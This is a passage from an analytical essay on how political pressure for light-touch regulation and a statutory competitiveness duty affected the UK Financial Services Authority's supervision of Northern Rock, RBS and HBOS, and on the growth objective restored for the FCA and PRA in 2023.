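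Ed Balls, the Treasury minister responsible for the City, gave a speech at Bloomberg's London office on 14 June 2006. According to Chris White's *Ed Balls on banks*, a local councillor's collection of quotations, Balls said that the FSA should continue "to deliver a light-touch and risk-based regulatory approach" and that nothing should put this approach at risk. In *Advantage*, an edited version of another speech, Balls called regulation a "competitive advantage" for the British economy.

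Balls's praise may have been harder for the FSA to resist than Blair's accusation that it was getting in the way of business. Balls had given the FSA credit for London's success, so any move towards stricter regulation could now look like a threat to that success.

At the time, an American exchange seemed likely to buy the London Stock Exchange, and British ministers feared that American rules would follow. In September Balls announced a law to block those rules. Investment Executive reported that the law was meant to protect the light-touch regime that had made London "a magnet for international business".

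The *Investment Exchanges and Clearing Houses Act 2006* let the FSA forbid a new rule by a British exchange or clearing house if the rule was "excessive". A rule counted as excessive if neither British nor EU law required it and it either was disproportionate or served no reasonable regulatory purpose. The Act applied regardless of who owned the exchange, but it covered only the exchange's own rules. It would therefore stop a foreign owner from importing American requirements through the exchange's rulebook, but it did not change how the FSA supervised banks. The finance professor Jayanth Varma had mildly favoured the idea, but in *UK Bill about Light Touch Regulation of Exchanges* he objected that the bill was "far too wide". Any exchange that proposed a rule would have to notify the FSA, whether or not a foreign company was involved.

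Ministers also gave the industry regular access. Brown set up a High Level Group on the City in October 2006, and Balls held a "City Competitiveness Breakfast" with industry leaders the next month, according to Mondo Visione's *UK Economic Secretary Leads Discussion On City Competitiveness* (2006).

New York's politicians were meanwhile worried about losing to London. Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Charles Schumer commissioned a McKinsey report, published in January 2007, that presented the FSA's principles-based regulation as a model for the United States. *The City's growth*, a Bank of England speech from the same year, quotes the report's finding that London was "building momentum relative to New York". The speech also mentions a British worry that finance was distorting the rest of the economy.

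British ministers cited American rules as a reason to keep London's light, while New York's leaders cited London's as a reason to loosen their own. Politicians in either city could always find some lighter rule in the other, so this kind of argument had no obvious end. McKinsey's praise also made the FSA's approach look proven, but it was based on London's share of international business, which is weak evidence that its banks were safe. A financial centre might attract business because its supervision is good or because it is lax, and the two are hard to tell apart in a boom.

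### Adair Turner's evidence

Adair Turner succeeded McCarthy as chairman in September 2008, the month Lehman Brothers collapsed. On 25 February 2009 Turner told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the FSA had not thought it was its job to question a bank's overall strategy. He said politicians had been asking the FSA "why are you being so heavy and intrusive" (Corporate Law and Governance, *UK*, 2009), rather than whether it looked closely enough at banks' business models. The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) adds that Turner found the same attitude in speeches by both main parties.

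Turner was not at the FSA when Blair, Brown and Balls made their speeches, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what ministers had said to McCarthy in private. He was also explaining how his organisation had supervised Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS before they failed, and political pressure was a convenient explanation because it shifted some of the blame. On the other hand, he had no record of his own at the FSA to defend, and his remarks embarrassed the government. He also acknowledged that he could say only with hindsight that he would have acted differently, according to Farrell (2009), in *FSA boss pledges 'revolution' as he rejects light-touch policy*.

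Competitiveness was also only a small part of what he described. The main fault he identified was that economists and regulators around the world had too much faith that markets correct themselves. His example of political pressure was about voters. He said that if the FSA had tried to restrain mortgage lending in 2004, people would have accused it of "preventing the democratisation of home ownership", an objection that a regulator with no international rivals could also have faced.

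Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, was closer to the events than Turner because he was already one of its managing directors in 2005. He told the Committee that the FSA had vetted senior bankers for honesty but not for competence. It had adopted this approach after a long debate in which the industry was "very, very clear" that firms should judge competence for themselves. Sants's account of pressure is more specific than Turner's, but the pressure he described came from the banks.

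Two outsiders thought any regulator would have struggled. The economist Charles Goodhart told the Committee that lenders, borrowers and nearly every politician would have opposed restraint during the boom. Mervyn King, the Governor of the Bank of England, said bankers would have lobbied the government and demanded proof that their risks would end badly, which the FSA could not have given.

Later official reports also support Turner. In its report on RBS, the FSA admitted that its approach had "responded to political pressures" for a light touch, according to a passage an MP read to the Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report)*, 2011). The Independent reported that the official report on HBOS, published in 2015, described a "sustained political emphasis" on a light touch and on keeping the UK's competitiveness in mind. The HBOS report makes the link to competitiveness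 more directly than Turner did. But the FSA wrote the first report and its successors published the second, so neither is fully independent of the FSA, whose failures they explain.

The Treasury Committee found Turner's account "plausible" but did not accept it as an excuse. It argued that Parliament had made the FSA independent and that the FSA "did not need permission from politicians to regulate financial institutions properly". The Committee took a similar line in 2016, conceding that the point about pressure "may have merit", according to Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*. The Committee had its own interest in the matter, since its members belonged to the parties whose speeches Turner blamed.

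### What came from the law and what came from ministers

The have-regard duty stayed the same from 2001 until the FSA's abolition in 2013, so it cannot explain why the pressure grew in 2005 and 2006. Ministers do not seem to have relied on it much. Neither Blair in his speech nor Brown at his launch mentioned it, and Blair described the FSA's purpose as setting clear rules and protecting consumers from fraud. When McCarthy explained the FSA's restraint that July, he relied mainly on proportionality and on weighing costs against benefits. Both considerations came from other parts of the Act and would have favoured a lighter approach even without any mention of London's competitive position.

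The speeches went further than the duty. They recommended a light touch, whereas the Act had only told the FSA to consider competitiveness. They also dealt with inspection and enforcement, which the duty affected only through the FSA's general policy. Blair's speech promised action on "over-zealous enforcement" across government.

Ministers could not order a light touch through a speech. Regulated firms funded the FSA through fees, so the Treasury could not punish it by cutting its budget. But the Treasury appointed the chairman and could remove him, which gave its opinions some weight.

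There is little sign of private written instructions. In 2011 HM Treasury released the electronically held letters that Chancellors and the Treasury's top official had sent to the heads of the FSA between 2005 and 2010. Only three of the eleven date from before September 2007, the month of the run on Northern Rock. Judging by their titles, one was about the chair of a compensation scheme and two were about teaching people to manage money at work. The release did not cover meetings, phone calls or letters from Blair and Balls, so it does not rule out private pressure. The pressure on record was public, and McCarthy could answer it by citing the FSA's four objectives or go along with it, for which section 2(3) gave him a legal reason.

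## How far competitiveness pressure explains the Authority's weak supervision

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, suffered a run by its depositors in September 2007. In October 2008 two much larger banks, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS, survived only with emergency help from the state. Official inquiries found that the FSA had supervised all three poorly, and that politicians had been urging it to regulate lightly for the sake of London's competitiveness. It is harder to show that this pressure caused the poor supervision, because the FSA's leaders had other reasons to leave banks alone and supervisors abroad made many of the same mistakes.

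### Northern Rock

The FSA monitored large firms partly through regular meetings with their managers. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the FSA's internal auditors found only eight such meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and early August 2007. Five took place on a single day and two were phone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings between January and early August 2007 alone. Northern Rock was also the only "high impact" firm without a risk mitigation programme, the list of problems that the FSA expected a firm to fix after a formal risk review. Until mid-2006, a department mainly responsible for insurance companies supervised the bank.

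*FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that supervisors proposed a formal review of Northern Rock every two years, but their managers set the interval at three. The FSA also did not require them to analyse the bank's finances for the review. Such an analysis might have shown that Northern Rock planned to grow fast by borrowing from financial markets, where funding dried up in August 2007. The department that oversaw big banks had lost 20 staff in four years, although its workload had grown.

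Much of the weak supervision was bad administration. Northern Rock's supervisors stopped keeping records of important meetings, which no minister had asked the FSA to do. According to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA placed the case at the "extreme end of the spectrum" and thought that better supervision might not have saved the bank. The staff cuts are easier to attribute to a policy of light supervision, but the FSA also believed that fewer, more skilled supervisors could do the job.

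### RBS

RBS is a better test of the FSA's policy, because the bank's supervisors mostly did what the FSA expected of them. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (FSA, 2011) blames the supervisory approach that the FSA's senior management had designed.

In early 2005 seven people supervised RBS, a bank that by the end of 2007 had 226,400 employees and operated in more than 50 countries. In February 2007 the FSA merged the RBS and Barclays teams under a single manager. By October 2007, counting half of the merged team, RBS had four and a half supervisors. The one person who covered both banks' investment banking business left in September 2007, and the FSA took until the end of April 2008 to find a replacement. A colleague covered the work in the meantime, on top of other duties.

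The FSA's few supervisors for RBS held 511 meetings with the bank between 2005 and its failure, slightly more than the average for its peers. But the FSA checked that the bank had managers and controls in place and then relied on them. It gave low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to find the cash to pay its debts as they fall due. In 2005 the supervisors identified RBS's heavy lending on commercial property as a key risk. They considered capping it or making the bank hold more capital, but chose to have RBS test how its loans would fare in a downturn. They then worried that the bank's leaders were not taking the tests seriously, but did not return to the tougher options.

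In 2007 RBS led a bid for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and the deal became one of the main causes of RBS's failure. The information RBS received from ABN AMRO in April amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". The law did not require RBS to obtain the FSA's approval, though the FSA might have been able to block the deal by less direct means. The FSA never formally considered whether the risks were acceptable.

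Some of the leniency was explicit policy. From 2006 the FSA offered well-run, cooperative firms a "regulatory dividend", which could mean fewer risk assessments or lower capital requirements. RBS received one that year and another in 2007. The FSA later concluded that it had been rewarding banks for behaviour that should have been the minimum.

The FSA's board paid little attention to whether banks were sound. Between January 2006 and July 2007 it discussed 61 major topics, and only one related to the financial risks banks were taking.

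### HBOS

The FSA identified many of the problems that mattered at HBOS but then stopped pressing the bank to fix them. In 2004 it commissioned the accountants PwC to examine how the bank managed risk. It also knew about the bank's dependence on market funding, its commercial property loans and its weak controls over fast growth abroad. According to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), by the FSA's successors, the FCA and PRA, the supervisors decided in late 2005 that the bank's controls were good and that it was "open and cooperative". The FSA then removed several items from HBOS's list of problems to fix as part of an internal drive to concentrate on the greatest risks, and the bank's progress on them appears to have slowed. The supervision team's manager changed three times in the period under review, which made it harder to notice a pattern.

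By the end of 2007 HBOS had £1 of shareholders' money for every £30 of assets, so a fall of little more than 3% in their value would have wiped the shareholders out. The FSA did not think it should criticise a bank's business model, partly because it feared acting as a "shadow director", an outsider who in effect runs a company.

Blair and Brown called for lighter regulation in May 2005, and the drive to shorten the lists began a few months later. The timing fits the theory that political pressure weakened supervision, but the inquiry explains the drive as the FSA's attempt to make the best use of too few staff, and mentions no instruction from ministers.

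HBOS is also a test case for industry capture, because its chief executive, James Crosby, sat on the FSA's board for much of this time. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that he had improperly influenced how the FSA supervised the bank.

### Whom the FSA punished

The FSA investigated RBS at length but brought no case against its senior managers. Its lawyers thought a case over the ABN AMRO bid had almost no chance of success, because there were "no codes or standards" for how thoroughly a buyer must examine its target, and other contested takeovers had involved equally little checking. Under the law, the FSA could punish a banker for a bad commercial judgement only if the judgement was clearly unreasonable given the information available at the time.

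The chance of winning (q in the enforcement model) was close to zero. The case would have failed even if no politician had mentioned competitiveness. An attorney general who had to prove that an AI company's safeguards were not "proportionate" could face the same difficulty, especially if the company's rivals had equally weak safeguards.

At HBOS the FSA investigated only one senior manager, Peter Cummings, who ran the division that lent to companies. It fined him £500,000 and partly banned him from the industry. It publicly censured the bank's subsidiary, Bank of Scotland, but did not fine it. In *Report into the FSA’s enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS*, Green (2015) judged this scope unreasonable because the FSA knew that the bank's problems went well beyond one division. Green concluded that it should at least have investigated the former chief executive, Andy Hornby, as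 well. The FSA had decided not to investigate Hornby in March 2010, although it accepted that the legal test for opening an investigation was met.

Green, a barrister commissioned by the regulators, said that staff were overwhelmed by the financial crisis and believed that cases against senior managers were extremely hard to win. The FSA had to show that an individual was personally to blame, which is difficult when a board makes decisions together over several years. The manager who led the Cummings investigation said that the team satisfied itself that it had a reasonable prospect of success "before we investigate". This is a demanding standard, because the purpose of an investigation is to find the evidence needed to succeed.

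The FSA made these decisions between 2009 and 2012, when the public was furious with banks and few politicians were calling for light-touch regulation. A regulator can therefore be timid about enforcement even without competitiveness pressure. The HBOS case also shows why it is hard to separate the effects of vague standards from those of weak enforcement. Nobody can know how strong the case against Hornby would have been, because the FSA did not investigate him.

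### London compared with New York

Two American law professors compared British and American enforcement in 2007. Howell Jackson's *Variation in the Intensity of Financial Regulation* collected figures on regulators' staff, budgets and sanctions in many countries. Britain's staffing and spending were not unusually low. Like other common-law countries, it spent more on financial regulation, relative to the size of its economy, than most of continental Europe did. But American authorities brought many more cases and imposed much heavier penalties, even after Jackson adjusted for the greater size of American markets. John Coffee's *Law and the Market* described the same contrast and added that the FSA spent a much smaller share of its budget on enforcement than the SEC did.

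These comparisons fit the FSA's reputation, but the raw counts behind them can mislead. The United States has many enforcers, including the SEC, the states and the industry's own regulatory bodies, so one fraud can produce several cases. The FSA was a single body that also supervised banks, insurers and thousands of small brokers, and much of its budget paid for work that the SEC doesn't do. A country may also punish more fraud because it has more fraud, and the United States had recently been through the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Counts of sanctions also leave out the many problems that the FSA settled by private letter.

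A few large cases can also dominate the totals. In 2005 the FSA fined the American bank Citigroup £13.9 million over a trading strategy in European government bonds, more than the total of all its fines in 2006.

Above all, sanctions measure how strictly a regulator enforces its rules, not how well it supervises banks, and Northern Rock, RBS and HBOS failed under weak supervision. A regulator can punish fraud severely and still let banks take ruinous risks that break no rules. American enforcers were the strictest in the world by Jackson's and Coffee's measures, yet the financial crisis began in the American mortgage market.

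Staff numbers are not a reliable guide either. Citi had 30 full-time American supervisors and needed a government rescue in 2008, while HSBC had a part-time FSA team of six and did not need one. Two banks are weak evidence, and the FSA was surely right to conclude later that six people were too few. But the number of supervisors matters less than what they look for and whether they can make a bank change what it does.

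### Whether strict enforcement drives business away

Coffee argued that strict enforcement can attract companies as well as deter them, whereas ministers' case for a light touch assumed that companies avoid strict jurisdictions. Investors in a foreign company run the risk that its managers or controlling shareholders will enrich themselves at the investors' expense. Listing in New York exposes those insiders to American enforcers, so investors should be willing to pay more for the shares, and the company can raise money more cheaply.

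Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz tested part of this idea in *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (2004). They compared foreign companies that had also listed in the United States with companies from the same countries that had not. At the end of 1997, investors valued the companies with an American listing 16.5% more highly relative to their assets. The premium was 37% for those on the major American exchanges.

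Better companies may be more likely to list in New York. In a later study, *Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* (2009), the same economists followed companies from 1990 to 2005 and controlled for lasting differences between them. Listing on an American exchange still brought a premium in every year, and the premium did not fall significantly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Blair had attacked for its cost. Listing on London's main market brought no premium in any year. Foreign listings had declined both in New York and on London's main market, and changes in the kinds of companies involved explained the decline better than any loss in the benefit of listing.

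This is good evidence against the simple claim that strictness drives business away. It doesn't show that enforcement produced the premium, because an American listing also brings a larger pool of investors and more attention from analysts. Coffee's argument also implies that some companies will stay away, because a controlling shareholder who profits from weak rules has good reason to avoid New York even if the other shareholders would gain from listing there. A minister who counts listings would see the companies that left, but not the higher value of those that stayed.

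The argument is weaker for banks. A shareholder who fears being cheated will pay extra for strict enforcement, but a depositor with a government guarantee has little reason to care how well the bank is supervised. A bank's shareholders may not welcome a supervisor who limits profitable risks either, since taxpayers may bear part of the loss. Strict bank supervision could therefore drive some business away from London in the short run and still be worthwhile, because it makes an expensive collapse less likely.

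### Political pressure or a shared mistake

The inquiries contain some direct evidence that pressure mattered. The FSA wrote in 2011 that if its leaders had proposed much tougher supervision before the summer of 2007, they would "almost certainly" have met complaints that they were harming London's competitiveness. The later inquiry into HBOS called such complaints "likely". Former members of the FSA's board gave more telling evidence when they told the review team they had largely accepted that it would be politically unacceptable for the FSA to go further than international standards required. The board also saw the letter in which McCarthy assured Blair that the FSA regulated lightly, and did not object to it.

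But nobody knows how ministers would have reacted to a tougher plan, because the FSA's leaders never proposed one. They may have held back because they expected to lose the argument, or because they saw no need for tougher supervision.

Blaming political pressure suited both the FSA and the coalition government that took office in 2010. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, the government's minister Hoban used the RBS findings to blame senior Labour politicians. The Treasury Committee's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* instead called the failures a serious indictment of the FSA's leaders "regardless of the prevailing assumptions and political pressures". The Committee was deciding who deserved blame, not what caused the failure, so political pressure may still explain the FSA's conduct even if it does not excuse it.

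The main rival explanation is that the FSA's leaders sincerely thought the banks were safe. The FSA's *Turner Review* (2009) traces the crisis to global causes. China and other countries with high savings bought huge quantities of government bonds, which pushed down the return on safe investments. Investors looked for higher returns, and banks supplied them by packaging loans into complicated securities. Regulators and economists widely believed that this made the system safer by spreading risk, and that markets would correct their own mistakes.

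If the FSA's leaders shared this belief, they would have left the banks alone even without pressure. In the model, they would have judged the benefit of intervening to be smaller than its cost, even before counting any political harm. Board members said they had discussed the risks to banks informally in 2006 and 2007 and thought them manageable. Their account is the strongest evidence against the pressure theory, although people who failed to foresee a disaster have a reason to say that everyone else failed to foresee it too.

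The failures of American bank supervision support the rival explanation. American supervisors had no equivalent of the FSA's duty to consider competitiveness, yet Ashby's *The Turner Review on the Global Banking Crisis* notes that a panel set up by Congress blamed the crisis partly on a "profound failure" of public risk management. Ireland's banks also collapsed, but its case doesn't support the rival explanation because its central bank had a legal objective to promote the country's financial services industry. American supervisors also faced competitive pressure, because banks could change regulators and there were fears in New York about competition from London. The American case therefore shows that supervision could fail badly without a competitiveness duty, but not that competitiveness pressure was harmless.

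Ashby also objected that Turner's diagnosis gave too little weight to how banks were run, and pointed out that some institutions had not followed the majority. If some bankers could see the danger, a supervisor with enough staff and a duty to ask might have seen it too.

The FSA was also distracted by two tasks that had little to do with keeping London attractive to financial firms. Parliament had made it responsible for tens of thousands of firms, and scandals over pensions and mortgages had made it worry about how they treated customers. Its campaign on that subject took up much of its bank supervisors' time. Then, in 2006 and 2007, many of its specialists were busy with the international capital rules known as Basel II, which required them to check the models that banks used to measure their own risks.

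These explanations account for different parts of the failure. The mistaken belief best explains why the FSA overlooked liquidity and trusted the capital rules, since regulators elsewhere did the same. It explains less well why the FSA assigned so few people to each big bank, since American supervisors shared the belief but assigned many more. The low staffing needs an explanation specific to Britain. Political pressure is one candidate, and the FSA's own preference for relying on a bank's managers is another.

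The belief and the pressure also strengthened each other. A minister who thinks that banks are safe sees strict supervision as only a disadvantage to London, and a regulator whom ministers praise for its restraint has less reason to check whether the banks are safe. Pressure probably made the FSA's approach harder to change, but the evidence doesn't show that the FSA would have supervised RBS or HBOS well without it.

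### The same duty after 2008

The best test of the legal duty's effect is to compare the FSA's supervision at different times. The duty remained in force until the FSA closed on 1 April 2013, so if the wording of the law had made supervision weak, supervision should have stayed weak until then.

By June 2011 the FSA's RBS team had grown to 23 people, about five times its size in October 2007, and its central group of risk specialists had grown from 87 to 253 since RBS failed. The FSA also dropped the regulatory dividend and began to judge for itself whether a bank's business model was sound. The change started before Turner arrived. The FSA began to reform its liquidity policy in 2007 and launched a programme to strengthen supervision in the spring of 2008. The change didn't require a new government either, since Gordon Brown, who had promised business a "limited touch" in 2005, was prime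 minister until May 2010.

Fines rose steeply too, according to the FSA's published totals:

| Year | Total fines, rounded |
|---|---|
| 2006 | £13 million |
| 2007 | £5 million |
| 2008 | £23 million |
| 2009 | £35 million |
| 2010 | £89 million |
| 2011 | £66 million |
| 2012 | £312 million |

Most of the jump in 2012 came from two fines for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Barclays was fined £59.5 million and UBS £160 million. Without these fines, the total would have been about £92 million, still roughly 17 times the 2007 figure. *Executive Chairman's Introduction* (Turner, 2013) traces the LIBOR cases to work that began in 2009, so the fines in any one year partly reflect decisions the FSA made much earlier.

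The fines are weaker evidence about the duty than they appear. Most were for mistreating customers or abusing markets rather than for reckless lending, and the FSA did not investigate most of HBOS's leaders in the same years. The duty also didn't formally apply to individual enforcement cases, although Green found that the FSA considered everything listed in section 2 when deciding whether to bring them. The growth of the supervision teams is a better test, because the duty covered the FSA's general policy.

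So the same wording was compatible with both a lenient FSA and a much stricter one. The difference came from the political climate, which changed the risks supervisors faced. Before 2007 a supervisor who challenged a successful bank risked complaints from the bank and from ministers, but after 2008 the greater risk was missing the next failure.

The comparison can't show how much of the change came from politics, because the crisis changed many other things at the same time. It discredited the belief that markets correct themselves, and it exposed misconduct that had been easy to miss in a boom. It also weakened the banks' threat to leave, since several now depended on the British state. The FSA had a new chairman and, from 2010, a new policy that tied fines to a firm's revenue. Any of these changes could have made the FSA stricter even if ministers had kept asking for a light touch.

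The duty may also have mattered in a way that this comparison can't detect. A clause that has no effect when everyone wants strict supervision could still help a minister or a bank argue for leniency when the economy is booming. Testing this would require a case in which the duty changed but the political climate stayed roughly the same.

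## Britain after 2013: the duty removed and then restored

Parliament closed the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between two new regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Financial Services Act 2012, which set up this system, dropped the FSA's duty to consider Britain's competitive position. In 2023 Parliament gave both regulators a stronger version of that duty.

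It is hard to isolate the effect of such a duty from either its removal or its restoration, because the political climate changed too. Politicians were angry with banks in 2012 and anxious about growth in 2023. The years in between are more informative, since ministers could still put pressure on the regulators even though the duty was gone.

### Why Parliament dropped the duty

In July 2010 the UK government published a consultation paper, *A new approach to financial regulation*. The government said there was "a strong argument" that too much concern for competitiveness had helped cause the regulatory failure before the financial crisis, by making light-touch regulation the accepted approach. It therefore questioned whether a body responsible for the safety of risk-taking banks should also look after their global competitiveness.

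Two Conservative peers tried to save the competitiveness duty in July 2012. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2012), Baroness Noakes argued that regulators would ignore competitiveness if the law stopped mentioning it. She said high standards were not enough because a regulator could apply them in a way that drove business away. Lord Flight said Luxembourg had built a large investment management industry that London could have had. But he called this a largely fiscal issue, so the example is weak evidence about regulators.

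The Treasury minister, Lord Sassoon, refused, saying the FSA's report on RBS had made clear that the competitiveness principle "severely impacted" the FSA's ability to regulate (Parallel Parliament, *249 Lord Sassoon debates involving HM Treasury*). He overstated the case, since the report mainly blamed the FSA's own approach to supervision. Martin Wheatley, who was about to lead the FCA, also opposed the duty. An opposition peer quoted him as saying that it "can only lead to compromises in regulation".

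Sassoon promised to look for an alternative, and the final Act required both regulators to have regard to the sustainable growth of the British economy. They still had to consider economic effects, but they no longer had to consider London's position against its rivals.

### Pressure without the duty

Wheatley lost his job in 2015. In *Cultural change in the FCA, PRA & Bank of England*, Spicer, Lindley and colleagues (2016) wrote that people widely saw this as "a political sacking orchestrated by the Treasury". They interviewed more than 60 people, including current and former regulators, though the FCA and PRA refused to cooperate. This perception doesn't prove the Treasury's motive, but it may have made Wheatley's successors more careful. Spicer and colleagues warned that the FCA was in danger of becoming "timid and cowed".

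The FCA also scrapped a review of bank culture. The government weakened a planned rule that would have required senior bankers to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent misconduct. Neither regulator had a competitiveness duty at the time, so repealing the duty didn't end the pressure.

Spicer and colleagues also criticised existing regulation. They found that the regulators' running costs had risen sixfold since 2000, to almost £1.2 billion a year, and that over 13,000 pages of rules and guidance favoured big banks over small ones.

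### What Parliament restored

After Brexit, Parliament let the regulators write many of the financial rules that had come from the EU, and it attached a new objective to this power. The regulators did not resist the objective as Wheatley had. In October 2022 the PRA's witness told MPs that the proposal struck "the correct balance", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*.

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 brought the objective into force on 29 August 2023. The objective differs from the 2000 duty in several ways.

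| | Have-regard duty of 2000 | Secondary objective of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must do | Consider it | Advance it "so far as reasonably possible" |
| Subject | Britain's competitive position, in the context of international finance | The competitiveness of the whole economy, "in particular" finance, and its growth in the medium to long term |
| Limits | One of seven matters to weigh; four objectives rank above it | The primary objectives rank above it; the regulator must align with relevant international standards |
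| Reporting | Yearly, with the other six matters | Two special reports in the first two years, as well as the annual report |

Suppose two rules would make banks equally safe, but one would cost the economy less. The FSA could have considered the difference and still chosen the more expensive one, but the PRA must choose the cheaper one if it reasonably can. The PRA must still reject a cheaper rule that would leave banks unsafe.

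The primary objectives do not specify how safe a bank has to be. Several levels of safety might count as sound, and the new objective gives regulators a reason to choose the one that is best for growth.

Like the old duty, the objective applies to general policy and not to individual enforcement decisions. But the City of London Corporation's *Regulating for growth* points out that it covers the policies behind those decisions, such as the FCA's Enforcement Guide. The Corporation, which governs and promotes London's financial district, wants regulators to make growth "a core consideration" in their enforcement practice, though it says it does not want low enforcement. A regulator could still adopt a policy of taking fewer cases of a certain kind to support growth, and no single decision would then have to mention growth.

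### The case for the objective

The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee examined the objective for more than a year and reported in 2025. It found a "deeply entrenched culture of risk aversion" at both regulators, according to Linklaters' *House of Lords Committee finds the FCA and PRA have a deeply*.

Slow approvals are probably the committee's best evidence. A bank that waits months for permission to appoint a finance director is no safer if the application spends most of that time in a queue. In a Lords debate of July 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026), peers complained that the FCA could repeatedly pause the legal deadline for such applications, which makes the deadline almost meaningless. In a survey of insurance firms in the London market, nearly nine in ten said slow approvals of senior managers strongly harmed their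 operations. Faster handling would help these firms with little or no loss of safety, and a regulator that has to report on growth has a reason to provide it.

Firms also complain about the total cost of regulation. Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2026), the record of a debate on the committee's report, includes a claim by the head of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan that regulation cost the company at least six times as much in Britain as in its next most expensive country. Lord Vaux, a committee member, conceded that such evidence may be anecdotal. The committee wanted the government to compare costs internationally, but the government replied that direct comparison was difficult, so the best-known figures come from firms that want the costs to fall.

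Another argument for the objective is that it makes a regulator explain in public how its decisions affect jobs and investment, which they do whether or not the law mentions them. The objective may also correct the bias towards caution that Tony Blair complained of in 2005. Vaux, too, thought that regulators expect to be blamed when something goes wrong, but he concluded that ministers who want lighter regulation should share the blame.

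Firms may also have reason to fear an enforcer with wide discretion. The committee found that they criticised regulators much more freely in private than in public. Miles Celic, who leads the lobby group TheCityUK, said one person feared that public criticism would bring "an enforcement punishment beating later". His account is second-hand, and no one gave an example of such retaliation, but a firm that depends on a regulator's goodwill may keep quiet even without one.

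### The case against it

The Treasury judges the regulators' progress partly by published measures. Noakes, who by 2026 chaired the Lords committee, complained that these measures cover little beyond the regulators' internal processes. The City of London Corporation wants tougher targets for authorisations once regulators meet the existing ones. Some peers went further and proposed requiring the Treasury to shorten the legal deadlines whenever regulators had met them for two years. Nobody proposed an equally visible measure of the managers the FCA wrongly approved. Biber's work on agencies with several tasks implies that staff under such targets might approve people too quickly, even if the law ranks safety above growth.

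Critics also doubt that helping the financial sector helps the economy. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Enisse Kharroubi found in 2012 that a country's financial sector tends to slow productivity growth once it passes a certain size. The campaign group Positive Money calculated that only 6% of British bank lending in 2025 went into productive investment. Noakes herself quoted that figure to the Lords. If it is right, a rule that makes lending easier may mostly raise house prices.

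Baroness Hayter, speaking for the Labour opposition in 2012, worried about consumers and warned of a "race to the bottom" in which firms move wherever regulation is cheapest. Vaux, who supports the objective, thought regulation had gone too far towards eliminating risk after 2008 but warned that it might now go too far the other way.

The government has supplied one of the better arguments against the objective. In July 2026 it refused to extend the objective to the Bank of England's regulation of clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and cover the loss if one side fails to pay. The minister said that the value of clearing houses depended on reliability and sound risk management, and that their regulation should not focus on growth in the same way as the regulation of other firms. The same could be said of the largest banks, whose failure can also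 spread through the whole system, yet the objective applies when the PRA regulates them.

The Act uses the same wording for administrative decisions and for decisions about how much risk to allow. The objective is easy to defend when it shortens queues and cuts duplicate paperwork, but much harder to defend in decisions about risk, because the harm from leniency may take years to appear.

### Pressure on regulators since 2025

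In January 2025 ministers openly replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices mergers and monopolies, because they wanted a chair who shared their priorities for growth. They replaced Marcus Bokkerink with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The authority then promised quicker and more predictable merger reviews. But in October 2025 it designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allows it to impose rules on how Google treats users and rivals. It had opened that investigation a week before Bokkerink left and continued it after the change of chair.

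Two months after replacing Bokkerink, the government announced that it would abolish an enforcer, the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the networks that carry card payments and bank transfers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the Financial Services and Markets Bill would transfer the regulator's functions to the FCA and preserve their substance, and some of its staff have already moved. In Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, a minister even praised the regulator as effective in driving competition. The case for the merger is that firms would deal with fewer regulators. The merger would also bring general policy on payment systems under the FCA's growth objective.

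In February 2024 the FCA proposed to announce more investigations at an early stage, if it judged this to be in the public interest. Its existing policy allowed it to name a firm under investigation only in exceptional circumstances. The FCA dropped the plan in March 2025 under pressure from industry and Parliament, including strong criticism from the Lords committee.

FIN.'s *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026) describes the policy that replaced it. The FCA can still name firms in exceptional circumstances, and can name those that operate without authorisation. It can also confirm an investigation that is already public, or announce one without naming the firm. It opened 23 investigations between June and December 2025. According to Mondaq's *Not necessarily naming and shaming*, it confirmed three of them, into John Wood Group, Drax and WH Smith, after the companies had announced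 them.

Publicity deters misconduct, so the FCA probably lost some deterrence when it retreated. But the firms had a good argument. Of the 81 investigations the FCA closed in the year to March 2025, 42 ended with no further action. If the FCA had named firms early, some would have suffered the publicity without the FCA establishing a breach.

Ministers have also given regulators general instructions to promote growth. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said in November 2024 that Britain had been "regulating for risk, but not regulating for growth". The Treasury sends the financial regulators letters setting out its priorities, and in 2025 it announced reviews of their performance. These instructions rely on the statutory objective, but they also remind regulators that the government appoints their leaders. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, called the objective "liberating". The FCA then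 asked the government to say how much risk it would tolerate, and pointed out that more risk-taking would mean some failures. The Lords committee wanted the government's strategy to be more specific about this, but Noakes said the strategy did not address it.

An informal request from a minister alone may have little effect. Bim Afolami, a former Treasury minister who had tried to change attitudes to risk, told the committee that a regulator could reply that ministers would not "be there for ever", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The 2026 Bill would make the pressure more permanent by requiring annual growth reports. It would also remove both regulators' duty to consider a separate list of principles, including proportionality. The Lords committee feared that this would effectively eliminate the framework of accountability to Parliament, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial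 Services Regulation Committee publishes letter on the Financial Services and Markets* (2026). The growth objective would remain, and it might carry more weight with fewer other considerations.

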